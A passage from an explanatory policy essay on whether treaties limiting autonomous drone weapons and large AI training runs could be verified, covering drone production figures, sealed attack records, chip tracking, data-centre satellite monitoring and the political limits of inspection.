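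A ban on autonomous targeting software would address the worry directly, but Gubrud and Altmann consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon has no autonomous option. A remotely controlled drone may already find, track and rank targets, then wait for its operator to approve an attack. Changing a software setting could be enough to let it attack without that approval.

Developing the software is easier to notice than storing it. Gubrud and Altmann expect militarily powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing, which would be difficult to hide. This is probably true of a swarm meant to attack warships, but it is less convincing for a small drone, which a few engineers could test indoors or at the front in a war where drones attack every day.

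The remaining option is to regulate use by requiring a responsible person to select every target and decide on every attack. Armies could keep their drones and most of their software. A violation would be an attack in which no responsible person made those decisions, so a treaty partner could not detect it by counting weapons.

Such a rule needs a definition of human selection. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy lets a weapon point out potential targets as long as an operator "selects" them. Gubrud and Altmann criticise it for not explaining what selecting involves, such as whether saying "go" is enough when the screen shows only one target. They want the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. They would exempt defences against incoming missiles and shells, because these leave no time for a human decision, but would never allow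 autonomous attacks on people.

History gives some reason to doubt that rules on how weapons are used will hold. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compared past attempts to restrict weapons and found that complete bans had mostly done better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances but not others. Early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, for example, collapsed in wartime. Mandatory human control looks more like the rules that failed. Its supporters see it as a ban on a kind of weapon, but to a soldier whose radio link is being jammed, it is a restriction on how to use the drone at hand.

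### Millions of small drones

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into the target using video from the drone's camera. Many of their parts are commercial. Ukraine made 800,000 military drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*.

Figures for Ukraine's drone production in 2026 differ. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put the country's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, across more than 160 companies. A November estimate in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* puts actual FPV output this year at 8 to 9 million. In July, President Zelensky said Ukraine produces 10 million drones of all kinds a year, with a target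 of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

Government purchasing records would not reliably show how many drones a country produces. Deliveries to the Ukrainian defence ministry's procurement agency rose almost 3.7 times in 2026, according to Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. The headline describes this as a rise in production, but national output seems only to have roughly doubled. Charities also buy drones, so the agency's share of purchases can change without any change in production.

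Most figures for Russia come from Ukraine, its enemy. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, citing military intelligence, said that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026 (Romanenko, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*, 2026). The Ukrainian General Staff says this is 3 million more than in 2025 (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year*, 2026), which would be a rise of about 70%. A Russian deputy defence minister said that drone deliveries to the army had more than doubled (Sputnik, *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025*, 2026), but he may have been counting other kinds of drone as well.

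Ukraine makes 8 million FPV drones a year, or about 22,000 a day. A 1% error in the annual count would be 80,000 drones.

Long-range attack drones are larger and less numerous. In January Russia was making 404 Iranian-designed Shahed-type drones a day and aiming for 1,000, according to Reuters' *Ukraine's top commander says Russia plans big boost in drone production* (2026). Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and also plans to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). These rates come to about 147,000 a year for Russia and 110,000 for Ukraine.

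Factories build large aircraft far more slowly than this. Ukranews reports that Russia's forces have received only 64 Su-34 and Su-35 combat aircraft in the whole war. Those aircraft have crews, but a large uncrewed aircraft also needs an assembly hall, trained maintenance staff and usually a runway. The American MQ-9 Reaper has a wingspan of about 20 metres and costs tens of millions of dollars, and the US Air Force has bought only a few hundred over about two decades. The largest uncrewed ships and submarines are built in shipyards and return to port, so a treaty partner could count them much as it counts crewed ones.

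### Which of START's tools would still work?

| START tool | Large uncrewed aircraft, ships and submarines | Small attack drones |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | Satellites could check it at airfields, shipyards and ports | Even published totals differ by millions |
| Type rule | Could count every armed vehicle of a type as autonomous | Would count nearly every drone an army owns |
| Visible differences | Can show whether it carries weapons, but not who chooses the target | Few, since soldiers can attach explosives to a civilian drone |
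| Declared bases | Practical, because the vehicles need them | Any van or cellar will do |
| Exhibitions | Could demonstrate size, payload and weapon fittings | Out of date as soon as the makers change the design |

A Reaper's wingspan would be about 67 pixels long in the best ordinary commercial satellite images, while a small quadcopter would fill roughly one pixel and would not appear if it were indoors.

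START's type rule, which counted lookalike bombers as equipped for nuclear cruise missiles, is probably the most useful of these tools for large vehicles. A treaty could count every large armed uncrewed aircraft as autonomous unless its owner showed inspectors a physical obstacle to autonomous firing, such as a weapon release with no connection to the onboard computer. But START's rule also depended on flight tests, and a test of autonomous targeting may look the same from outside as a remotely piloted flight. The treaty would therefore have to assume autonomy without waiting for evidence of a test.

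For small drones, the same rule would in effect limit all of them. Scharre and Lamberth accept this consequence and suggest that states could ignore the software and restrict features that are easy to observe and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance and payload. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, including remotely piloted ones. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile because nobody could easily check which missiles had nuclear warheads.

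If the limit were set by size or payload, satellites and inspectors could detect large aircraft above it, and exhibitions would reveal little beyond dimensions and fittings. The main gap would be weapons just below the threshold. Range would be harder to limit because it depends on fuel, engine efficiency and warhead weight, and long-range drones can be fairly small. Shahed-type drones, for example, can hit cities far behind the front but are small enough to launch from a truck.

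The larger problem is how much a limit would weaken the militaries that accept it. According to the Ukrainian government, FPV drones cause 60% of Russian army losses. Neither Russia nor Ukraine would give up its small armed drones to make autonomy easier to verify. A limit on large uncrewed bombers or submarines would weaken their owners much less, but it would not cover the weapons that armies use most.

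A treaty could instead limit what autonomous weapons may attack. It might allow them to target radars or ships, but not people. Inspectors could sometimes check this from the hardware, because a seeker that homes in on radar signals cannot find a person. Cameras can be used to find almost any target, so for weapons that carry them, most of the evidence would come from the site of an attack. Investigators could establish that a drone had killed people in a field, but not whether a pilot had chosen them or software had mistaken them for a vehicle. The rule would expose few secrets, largely because it would produce little evidence before an attack.

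### Counting at the factory

START placed permanent monitors at three factories that made mobile missiles. For Ukraine's FPV drones alone, the same approach would need monitors at more than 160 companies, which make an average of about 50,000 drones each. A drone company could also move its assembly line to another building much faster than a missile factory could.

Shahed-type drones may be a better candidate. According to *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026), leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, describe a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan that could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise output by 78% by 2029. Such a plant is fixed and would be hard to hide. But carbon fibre has many civilian uses, and a manufacturer that expected inspectors might build the drones from something else.

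The leaked figures also suggest that outside estimates are uncertain. If an extra 28,000 bodies is a 78% increase, the starting point is about 36,000 drones a year, roughly a quarter of the annual total implied by 404 a day. The two figures may cover different drones, and the higher one may include cheap decoys. Negotiators would have to agree on which drones count before a treaty could set a limit.

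A treaty could also count drone warheads. The Russian plan for 2026 includes 7.8 million of them for various kinds of drones. Warheads are easier than airframes to recognise as military, but they are even smaller, and soldiers can make their own from grenades and shells. START avoided counting stored warheads for a similar reason.

### Inspecting one part of the software

Armed forces are unlikely to let foreign inspectors read all the software in a military drone. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes giving inspectors access only to a "verification zone" in each drone, which would contain the system that releases its weapons. The rest, including the operating system, could stay closed. Inspectors would assume that the closed parts contained AI, then trace where the release system gets its instructions.

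A small program between the two parts could let a navigation AI send a target's coordinates but block any order from that AI to fire. The owner could instead leave out the wiring between the two parts, which would be easier to check and harder to reverse.

Such an inspection could detect a weapon release that the onboard AI can trigger, but it might miss an AI at the other end of the radio link. If the drone fires only on command from its ground station, the aircraft could pass every test while a computer on the ground issued the commands. Inspectors would also have to examine the ground station and any network connected to it.

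Mittelsteadt accepts that opening even part of the system creates cybersecurity risks, and that armed forces would probably have to build the separation into new designs because many existing systems are too interconnected. That seems feasible for a large aircraft that takes years to develop, but it would be much harder for small drones from 160 companies that keep changing their designs.

An owner could also change the software as soon as the inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth think this makes inspections a weak solution until someone finds a reliable way to detect changes. Such changes also undermine random sampling, because inspectors who examined 23 of 60 aircraft and found nothing wrong would know little about those same aircraft a week later.

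Mittelsteadt's remedy uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a mathematical function calculates from a file. His example function turns the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. Changing a single letter would produce a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text. Inspectors could keep the hash of the approved software, calculate it again on a later visit and compare the two. A device on the drone could also do this regularly and broadcast the results.

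This would expose almost nothing about the code. But it would work only if the device examined the program actually running, since a cheat could store an approved copy for the device and run a different program. Legitimate updates would change the hash too, and in wartime an army may update its drones so often that inspectors could never keep up.

Looking for AI chips would be less intrusive than reading software. If the weapon release has no such chip and no connection to one, an AI probably does not control it. Mittelsteadt recommends this only as a first check. He considers it better suited to large drones, which need fast processing, than to small ones, which may manage with an ordinary processor. The check has probably become less useful since he wrote, because ordinary phone processors now include circuits for AI. A large drone may also have an AI chip just for navigation.

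### Sealing the record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann avoid the question of what a drone could do by checking what it did. Their proposed treaty would require armies to keep evidence that a person ordered each attack, and an international organisation could later ask to see it. It would work like this:

1. The operator's console records the video on the screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
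2. When the operator orders an attack, a "glass box" in the console calculates a hash of this record and stores it with the time. The name refers to the box's published design, which anyone can examine.
3. The console sends the hash and time to another glass box on the drone, which also stores the time when the weapon fired and a hash of the drone's own data.
4. Inspectors periodically collect the hashes, while the army keeps the records themselves.
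5. Months later, the organisation can request the record of a particular attack, calculate its hash and compare it with the one on file.

If someone had edited the record, the hashes would not match. If the weapon fired before the recorded command, the command could not have caused the attack. If the drone had no hash from the console, there would be no proof that the two had been in contact.

The organisation could check attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for a human, or swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control. Random checks would be quite efficient. If 1% of attacks had no valid record of human control, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, whether the army had carried out ten thousand attacks or a million.

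That calculation assumes that the organisation has a complete list of attacks and the records are true. A hash shows that nobody has changed a record since the glass box sealed it, but not that the record was accurate when it was sealed. An operator might approve every target the software suggested without checking it, and the video would still show a hand on the controls. An army could also use unregistered drones with no glass boxes. The other side would see those attacks, though, and could report times and places for which there was no record.

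The more serious gap is that an army could keep autonomous software ready for a major war and comply fully until it loaded the software. Sealed records could not meet the American standard of detecting a significant violation in time to respond, because they provide no evidence until after an attack. They might still discourage routine violations in a long war, where governments care about their reputations and expect their enemies to copy what they do.

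The scheme is also hard to apply to FPV drones, because an attack destroys both the drone and any box on board. Altmann suggests that the drone send its data to the console before impact and that the console calculate both hashes, but then the army's own console would produce both pieces of evidence.

Sending the data would also require a working radio link. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* points out that armies want autonomy partly because it lets weapons keep operating when the link fails. If jamming cut the link just before impact, the record would stop at the same point whether the drone flew on to the operator's target or chose another.

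The scheme still involves counting. Gubrud and Altmann would require every remotely operated weapon to be registered, and inspectors would have to check the glass boxes. This is practical for a few hundred large aircraft but not for 22,000 new drones a day, each of which may fly only once. Inspectors might do better to register the consoles, since one console can control many drones and usually survives the attack.

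A thief who stole the database of hashes could learn how often an army attacked and when, because each hash comes with a time, although Gubrud and Altmann say the database would reveal only gibberish. The full records would reveal much more, including the quality of the cameras and how operators choose targets. Altmann expects armies to release these records after some months, when they no longer affect the fighting. Even then, a government might refuse in order to hide a possible war crime, because a video showed that its operator had seen civilians before firing. The refusal would look like evidence that the weapon was autonomous.

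The equipment should not be expensive, since armies routinely record remotely controlled attacks and the hashing software already exists. But in 2024, eleven years after the original proposal, Altmann still listed developing and testing the glass boxes among the remaining work.

### Can a ban work without counting?

States have complied with several bans that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets, lasers designed to blind people permanently, and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. Scharre and Lamberth's explanation is that most successful bans cover weapons with limited military value. The laser ban still allows armies to dazzle an enemy temporarily, so they give up little by obeying it. Autonomous weapons can react faster than human operators and keep working through jamming, so they would be harder to give up.

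Landmines are a better test case for small drones because they are also cheap, small and numerous. The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines has no formal inspection regime. Its members report on the mines they stockpile and destroy, and a monitoring project run by non-governmental organisations unofficially verifies compliance. Scharre and Lamberth consider the ban largely successful, although the United States, Russia and China never joined.

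In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared a Russian attack. They did so openly, so better verification would not have kept them in. A ban without inspectors can change what many governments do, but may fail where a government thinks it needs the weapon to survive.

The ban on chemical weapons is weaker evidence that a treaty can work without verification, because it includes a good deal of verification. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how the treaty's inspectors visit declared sites, take samples and compare countries' declarations with trade records. Members can also demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), citing a 2021 source, reports that none had taken place. The same paper notes that the treaty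 banning biological weapons has no formal verification and that states have notoriously violated it.

Syria's use of poison gas suggests that investigating attacks afterwards is not enough. The government used the gas against its own people, who could not retaliate in kind. The chemical weapons inspectorate's investigators took until April 2020 to conclude that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states restrain themselves in war mainly because they fear that the enemy will respond in the same way, and an investigation cannot create that fear when the victims cannot retaliate.

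Autonomous attacks would also be harder to investigate. Gas leaves chemical traces, and a mine is itself evidence that mines were used. A drone that chose its own target leaves much the same wreckage as one controlled by a pilot, so investigators would need the drone's memory or its owner's records to tell which it was.

Verification might be easier when drones are used in large numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that one drone in a hundred failed to explode and landed with its memory readable. After 299 launches, the other side would have a 95% chance of getting at least one to examine. However, owners could encrypt or erase the memory. Finding targeting software would also show only that the drone could choose a target, so it would be much stronger evidence of a violation under a ban on the capability than under a rule on its use.

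### Two years to write the rules

Countries have held expert discussions on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 the latest talks in Geneva ended with a pledge to develop new rules within two years, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement left the legal status of the rules undecided. One diplomat who favoured new laws said the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

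The undecided legal status may matter less than it seems, because Scharre and Lamberth found that whether an agreement was legally binding had little bearing on its success. They put more weight on a weapon's military value, the clarity of the rule, the number of countries that have to agree, and whether each can see what the others are doing. Autonomous weapons do badly on all four. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the reluctant countries include those that have the technology.

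Non-binding rules could still include inspections. The Vienna Document, a political agreement among the countries of Europe, North America and Central Asia, lets them visit each other's bases and observe each other's military exercises. Altmann recommends similar measures for remotely controlled weapons, along with exchanges of photographs and data on each type. These would work best for large vehicles, and governments could start them before agreeing on a definition of autonomy.

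Negotiators have not yet agreed on a text, so the rules may or may not include verification. Altmann noted in 2024 that verification had played surprisingly little part in the debate. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended work on technical ways to verify it. Altmann also warned that governments have sometimes opposed treaties on the pretext that they could not be verified. Opponents of binding rules could do the same if negotiators leave verification until last.

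## Counting chips and data centres instead of weapons

Inspectors can't count millions of small drones or easily learn what software they run. Some researchers instead propose limiting the data centres where companies and governments train AI models. These buildings are large enough for satellites to photograph. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for months, and the chips' processing capacity, known as compute, is easier to measure than the finished model's abilities.

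Most of these proposals aim to restrain or supervise advanced AI in general, with weapons as a side concern. The military AI they would cover is mostly not the kind that steers a small drone.

### A data centre seen from above

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how much outsiders can learn from satellite images. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, uses them to trace the site's construction. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. By June 2025 the first building was complete, and blurs of colour over the cooling towers showed that fans were turning, so the analysts judged it operational. In May 2026 cars parked outside another building helped to show that it had opened too.

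Epoch AI estimates that the site now uses 170 megawatts for computing and has as much compute as 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit of compute.

| | Bomber base | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it hard to hide | Long runway, hangars, guarded weapons stores | Cooling equipment and a very large power supply |
| How fast it can grow | Slowly; Russia builds about one strategic bomber a year | About two years from starting a building to full operation at Horinger |
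| What satellites can count | Aircraft in the open | Buildings and cooling towers, but not chips |
| What satellites can't tell | Whether some bombers can carry nuclear weapons | What the chips are computing |
| What can leave | Bombers, which need another long runway | Chips in a truck, or a trained model over a cable |

Counting the chips takes more than photographs. For Horinger, the analysts also used company disclosures and a report that about 76% of the area's racks were occupied. If only half were occupied, their estimate would be about 50% too high.

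The number of large sites is still manageable, but verification would have to cover more than a few famous companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The sites are also growing much faster than bomber fleets ever did. The largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a limit on site size could soon look very low.

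### Baker's lessons from nuclear inspections

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a 2023 paper by Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, examines what designers of AI treaties could learn from nuclear inspections. It finds that the strongest systems for checking non-proliferation, American-Russian arms limits and test bans had no known major failures.

The IAEA's earlier inspections did worse. They concentrated on declared nuclear sites, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to those sites. The agency learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many governments then gave its inspectors more power to look for undeclared sites.

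Much of the system that Baker sketches for AI resembles START's inspection system. Each advanced chip would have a unique identifier, and its owner would declare its location. Inspectors would choose identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. Monitors at chip factories would look for undeclared shipments. Inspectors would also watch the destruction of old chips and could demand access to suspected sites.

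As with drones, inspectors would need to check only a small random sample. Checking about 300 chips would very probably expose an owner who had secretly moved 1% of a large stock elsewhere.

Other nuclear verification methods have no equivalent for AI. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can detect, but training a model leaves no similar trace. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to determine what software does. However, the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than the one for uranium.

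Baker concludes with "qualified optimism" that depends on two preparations, which he calls "tall orders". Engineers would need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data and software. Governments would need to start with a limited system, as the IAEA did by inspecting only research reactors at first, and give it the legal powers to expand.

Baker's conclusion covers only training that needs large numbers of specialised chips. He also expected governments to accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they considered AI less urgent. He points out that neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried to keep forces far above the agreed limits. The nuclear record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows how well the inspections would have caught such an attempt.

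### From a chip inventory to an inspection

The most detailed proposals since then measure training runs in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. This limit is very strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Other proposals would set the limit as high as 10^27.

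Taken together, the proposals would work roughly like this:

1. **Inventory.** Governments find existing chips through mandatory reports, sales records and intelligence, and owners move them to monitored sites. Scher and colleagues would allow no group of chips with more compute than 16 H100s anywhere else.
2. **New chips.** Inspectors follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. This is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors.
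3. **Declared runs.** Developers declare what they plan to train and, above a threshold, wait for approval.
4. **Usage records.** The chips keep logs, or separate devices record their power use and the data passing between them.
5. **Checks.** Computers that both sides trust rerun parts of the declared work and compare the results. Inspectors also check that all the declared work adds up to what the chips could have done in that time.
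6. **Inspection.** Inspectors look for tampering and can visit suspected sites. Scher and colleagues expect them to need continuous access to the chips at first.

The limit of 16 chips fits the thresholds fairly well. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If 30% of that capacity is put to use, 16 H100s would take 24 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, but more than six years to reach 10^24.

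Accounting for all the computation is harder at a large site. At the same rate, 100,000 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. A 1% error would be 2.3 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the amount that Scher and colleagues would ban. The same error would hardly matter if the ban were set at 10^27. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, partly because approximate methods may not distinguish small violations from noise.

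Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from inference, the everyday use of a finished model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software has identified training with 95% accuracy, but that nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion.

More recent work did test some forms of evasion. Chips that train a model together work in step, so their power use has a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter can usually detect this rhythm within a day, even when the owner hides training inside declared inference. The best disguise was still undetected after a day in about one run in seven, but it needed 93% more compute to get the same result. These results are encouraging, though a government with years to prepare might find a better disguise.

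Records of network traffic could provide separate evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would capture the data entering and leaving a group of chips, so that both sides could verify it later. The device is still a schematic design.

Baker and his colleagues want several such methods to overlap, so that a cheat who gets past one may still be caught by another. They add whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, which governments could use with little preparation. They expect that cheats could evade the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

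### Data centres that nobody declares

All of this applies only to chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they concentrate on controlling known data centres and pay less attention to finding hidden ones. The IAEA made the same mistake before 1991, when its inspections concentrated on declared nuclear sites.

How easily a hidden site can be found depends largely on its cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. A program that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its satellite images and missed all four below that size.

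A hidden site's capability depends on where the treaty sets the limit. These times again assume that 30% of an H100's capacity does useful work. The last column uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run it lists. Newer models have probably used more.

| Size of site | Could satellites find it? | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
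| 100 H100s | No | 13 months | 530 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Probably not | 39 days | 53 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Mostly, unless the owner conceals it | 4 days | 5 years |
| 100,000 H100s | Very likely, though not certainly | 9 hours | 6 months |

A ban on training runs of Grok 4's size would be fairly easy to check by satellite, because completing one in a reasonable time would require an enormous site. Checking a ban at 10^24 FLOP would depend on tracking chips and on informants, since a site that satellites would probably miss could complete a run of that size in six weeks.

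As programmers find more efficient methods, smaller training runs can produce models that once needed large ones, so a treaty that limits compute would have to keep lowering its threshold to hold back the same abilities. If it kept the threshold fixed, inspectors would have more and more runs to check as runs grow larger. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

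Tracking new chips would not account for those already made. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace many of the others, but that around a million might remain untraced. Hiding all of these in one place would be very difficult, but about a thousand would be enough for the six-week site.

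### Daley's three warnings

Even if the technology worked, governments might not accept it. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but no measurement could settle how many were enough. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

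Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. It would only protect each side from surprise, without setting a ceiling. He first warns about the transparency-security trade-off. To check that a run is below the threshold, a monitor may want to know how the owner has connected its chips and how busy they are. Those facts could also reveal which sites do national security work and how a company organises its most valuable research.

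He also warns that better analysis makes the leak worse. AI can help find a hidden training run, but it can also combine harmless-looking reports with power data, job advertisements and satellite images to work out a rival's plans. Before handing over data, the monitored government must also consider what future software might extract from it.

The third is that "adequate" verification is a political judgement. Tests can show how often a method fails, but politicians decide how much risk to accept. Opponents of an agreement can present any conceivable way to cheat as proof that it is unverifiable.

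Daley's main argument is that these problems make each other worse. Fear of spying leads a government to share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic critics of the agreement then cite this doubt to demand closer monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

This is plausible, but the cycle is not inevitable. In New START inspections, soft covers let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design, which reduced the risk of spying without making the count less certain. Some of the secrets are also already public, such as the location and estimated size of Horinger. But New START inspectors needed only a count, while an AI inspector has to learn something about how the chips are being used, which is what governments and companies most want to protect.

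Daley proposes several remedies, which he expects to slow the cycle but not stop it:

- **Filterability.** The system should separate proof of compliance from everything else, and let the monitored side check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six small tasks, but not in a whole system facing a hostile government.
- **Testing the doubts.** Experts whom both sides trust should test possible ways to cheat under conditions agreed in advance. They would publish their conclusions and margins of error without publishing instructions. Critics could still object, but they would find it harder to invent a new technical problem whenever an agreement was close.
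- **Joint trials.** Scientists from both sides should test equipment before governments fix their positions. A similar group spent two decades on methods for a nuclear test ban, which would be far too slow for AI.
- **Checks during training.** Monitors need to discover a forbidden run before it ends, because the owner can copy the finished model. The agreement should provide for quick challenges and set penalties that increase with the violation.

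None of these would help if one government expected a lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage. That government would have little reason to warn its rival, as Daley acknowledges. The agreement he imagines depends on neither side being confident of such a lead.

### Which military AI could a compute limit reach?

Consider the model that a small drone might use to recognise vehicles. No standard figure exists for its training, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose the model performs 10^10 operations to examine one image. Training on an image takes about three times as many, because the software also has to work out how to adjust the model. The developers use a million images and show the model each one 100 times, which makes 10^8 viewings:

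3 × 10^10 × 10^8 = 3 × 10^18 FLOP

| | Largest run listed by Epoch AI | Small onboard vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Time on one H100 | About 53,000 years | About 3 hours |
| Compared with the 10^22 threshold for monitoring | 50,000 times as much | 0.03% |

The large run takes about 170 million times as much compute as training the drone's model. Even if the estimate for the drone were 3,000 times too low, its model would still fall below the strictest proposal's monitoring threshold. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover a student training a model on one good chip.

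A compute limit could restrict the training of new large models, which armed forces might use to analyse intelligence, plan operations or break into computer networks. It could also partly restrict the use of such models, if they ran on thousands of chips in monitored data centres. It would do little to restrict small models or those a government had already trained. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise lists limits on large military models as a possible rule, but warns that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

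A trained model is a file that its owner can copy to any number of machines without another training run. This is a more basic difference from bombers, which take years to replace. Adapting an existing model to military work also takes much less compute than training it did. Scher and colleagues would set a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for such further training, but that is still more than 30,000 times what the drone's model needs.

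Even if inspectors can measure a training run precisely, they may not be able to tell whether its purpose is military. The same chips can serve both a chatbot and an intelligence agency, and so can a single large model. A limit on compute would therefore have to treat all large models alike, much as START counted every lookalike bomber as equipped for cruise missiles. Such a limit would mostly affect civilian companies, whereas START's rule affected air forces.

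Inspectors could instead try to identify military models from their training data, for example by looking for data on weapons. But they would need to see some of the most secret material in the data centre, and a general model trained only on ordinary text and images might still be useful to an army.
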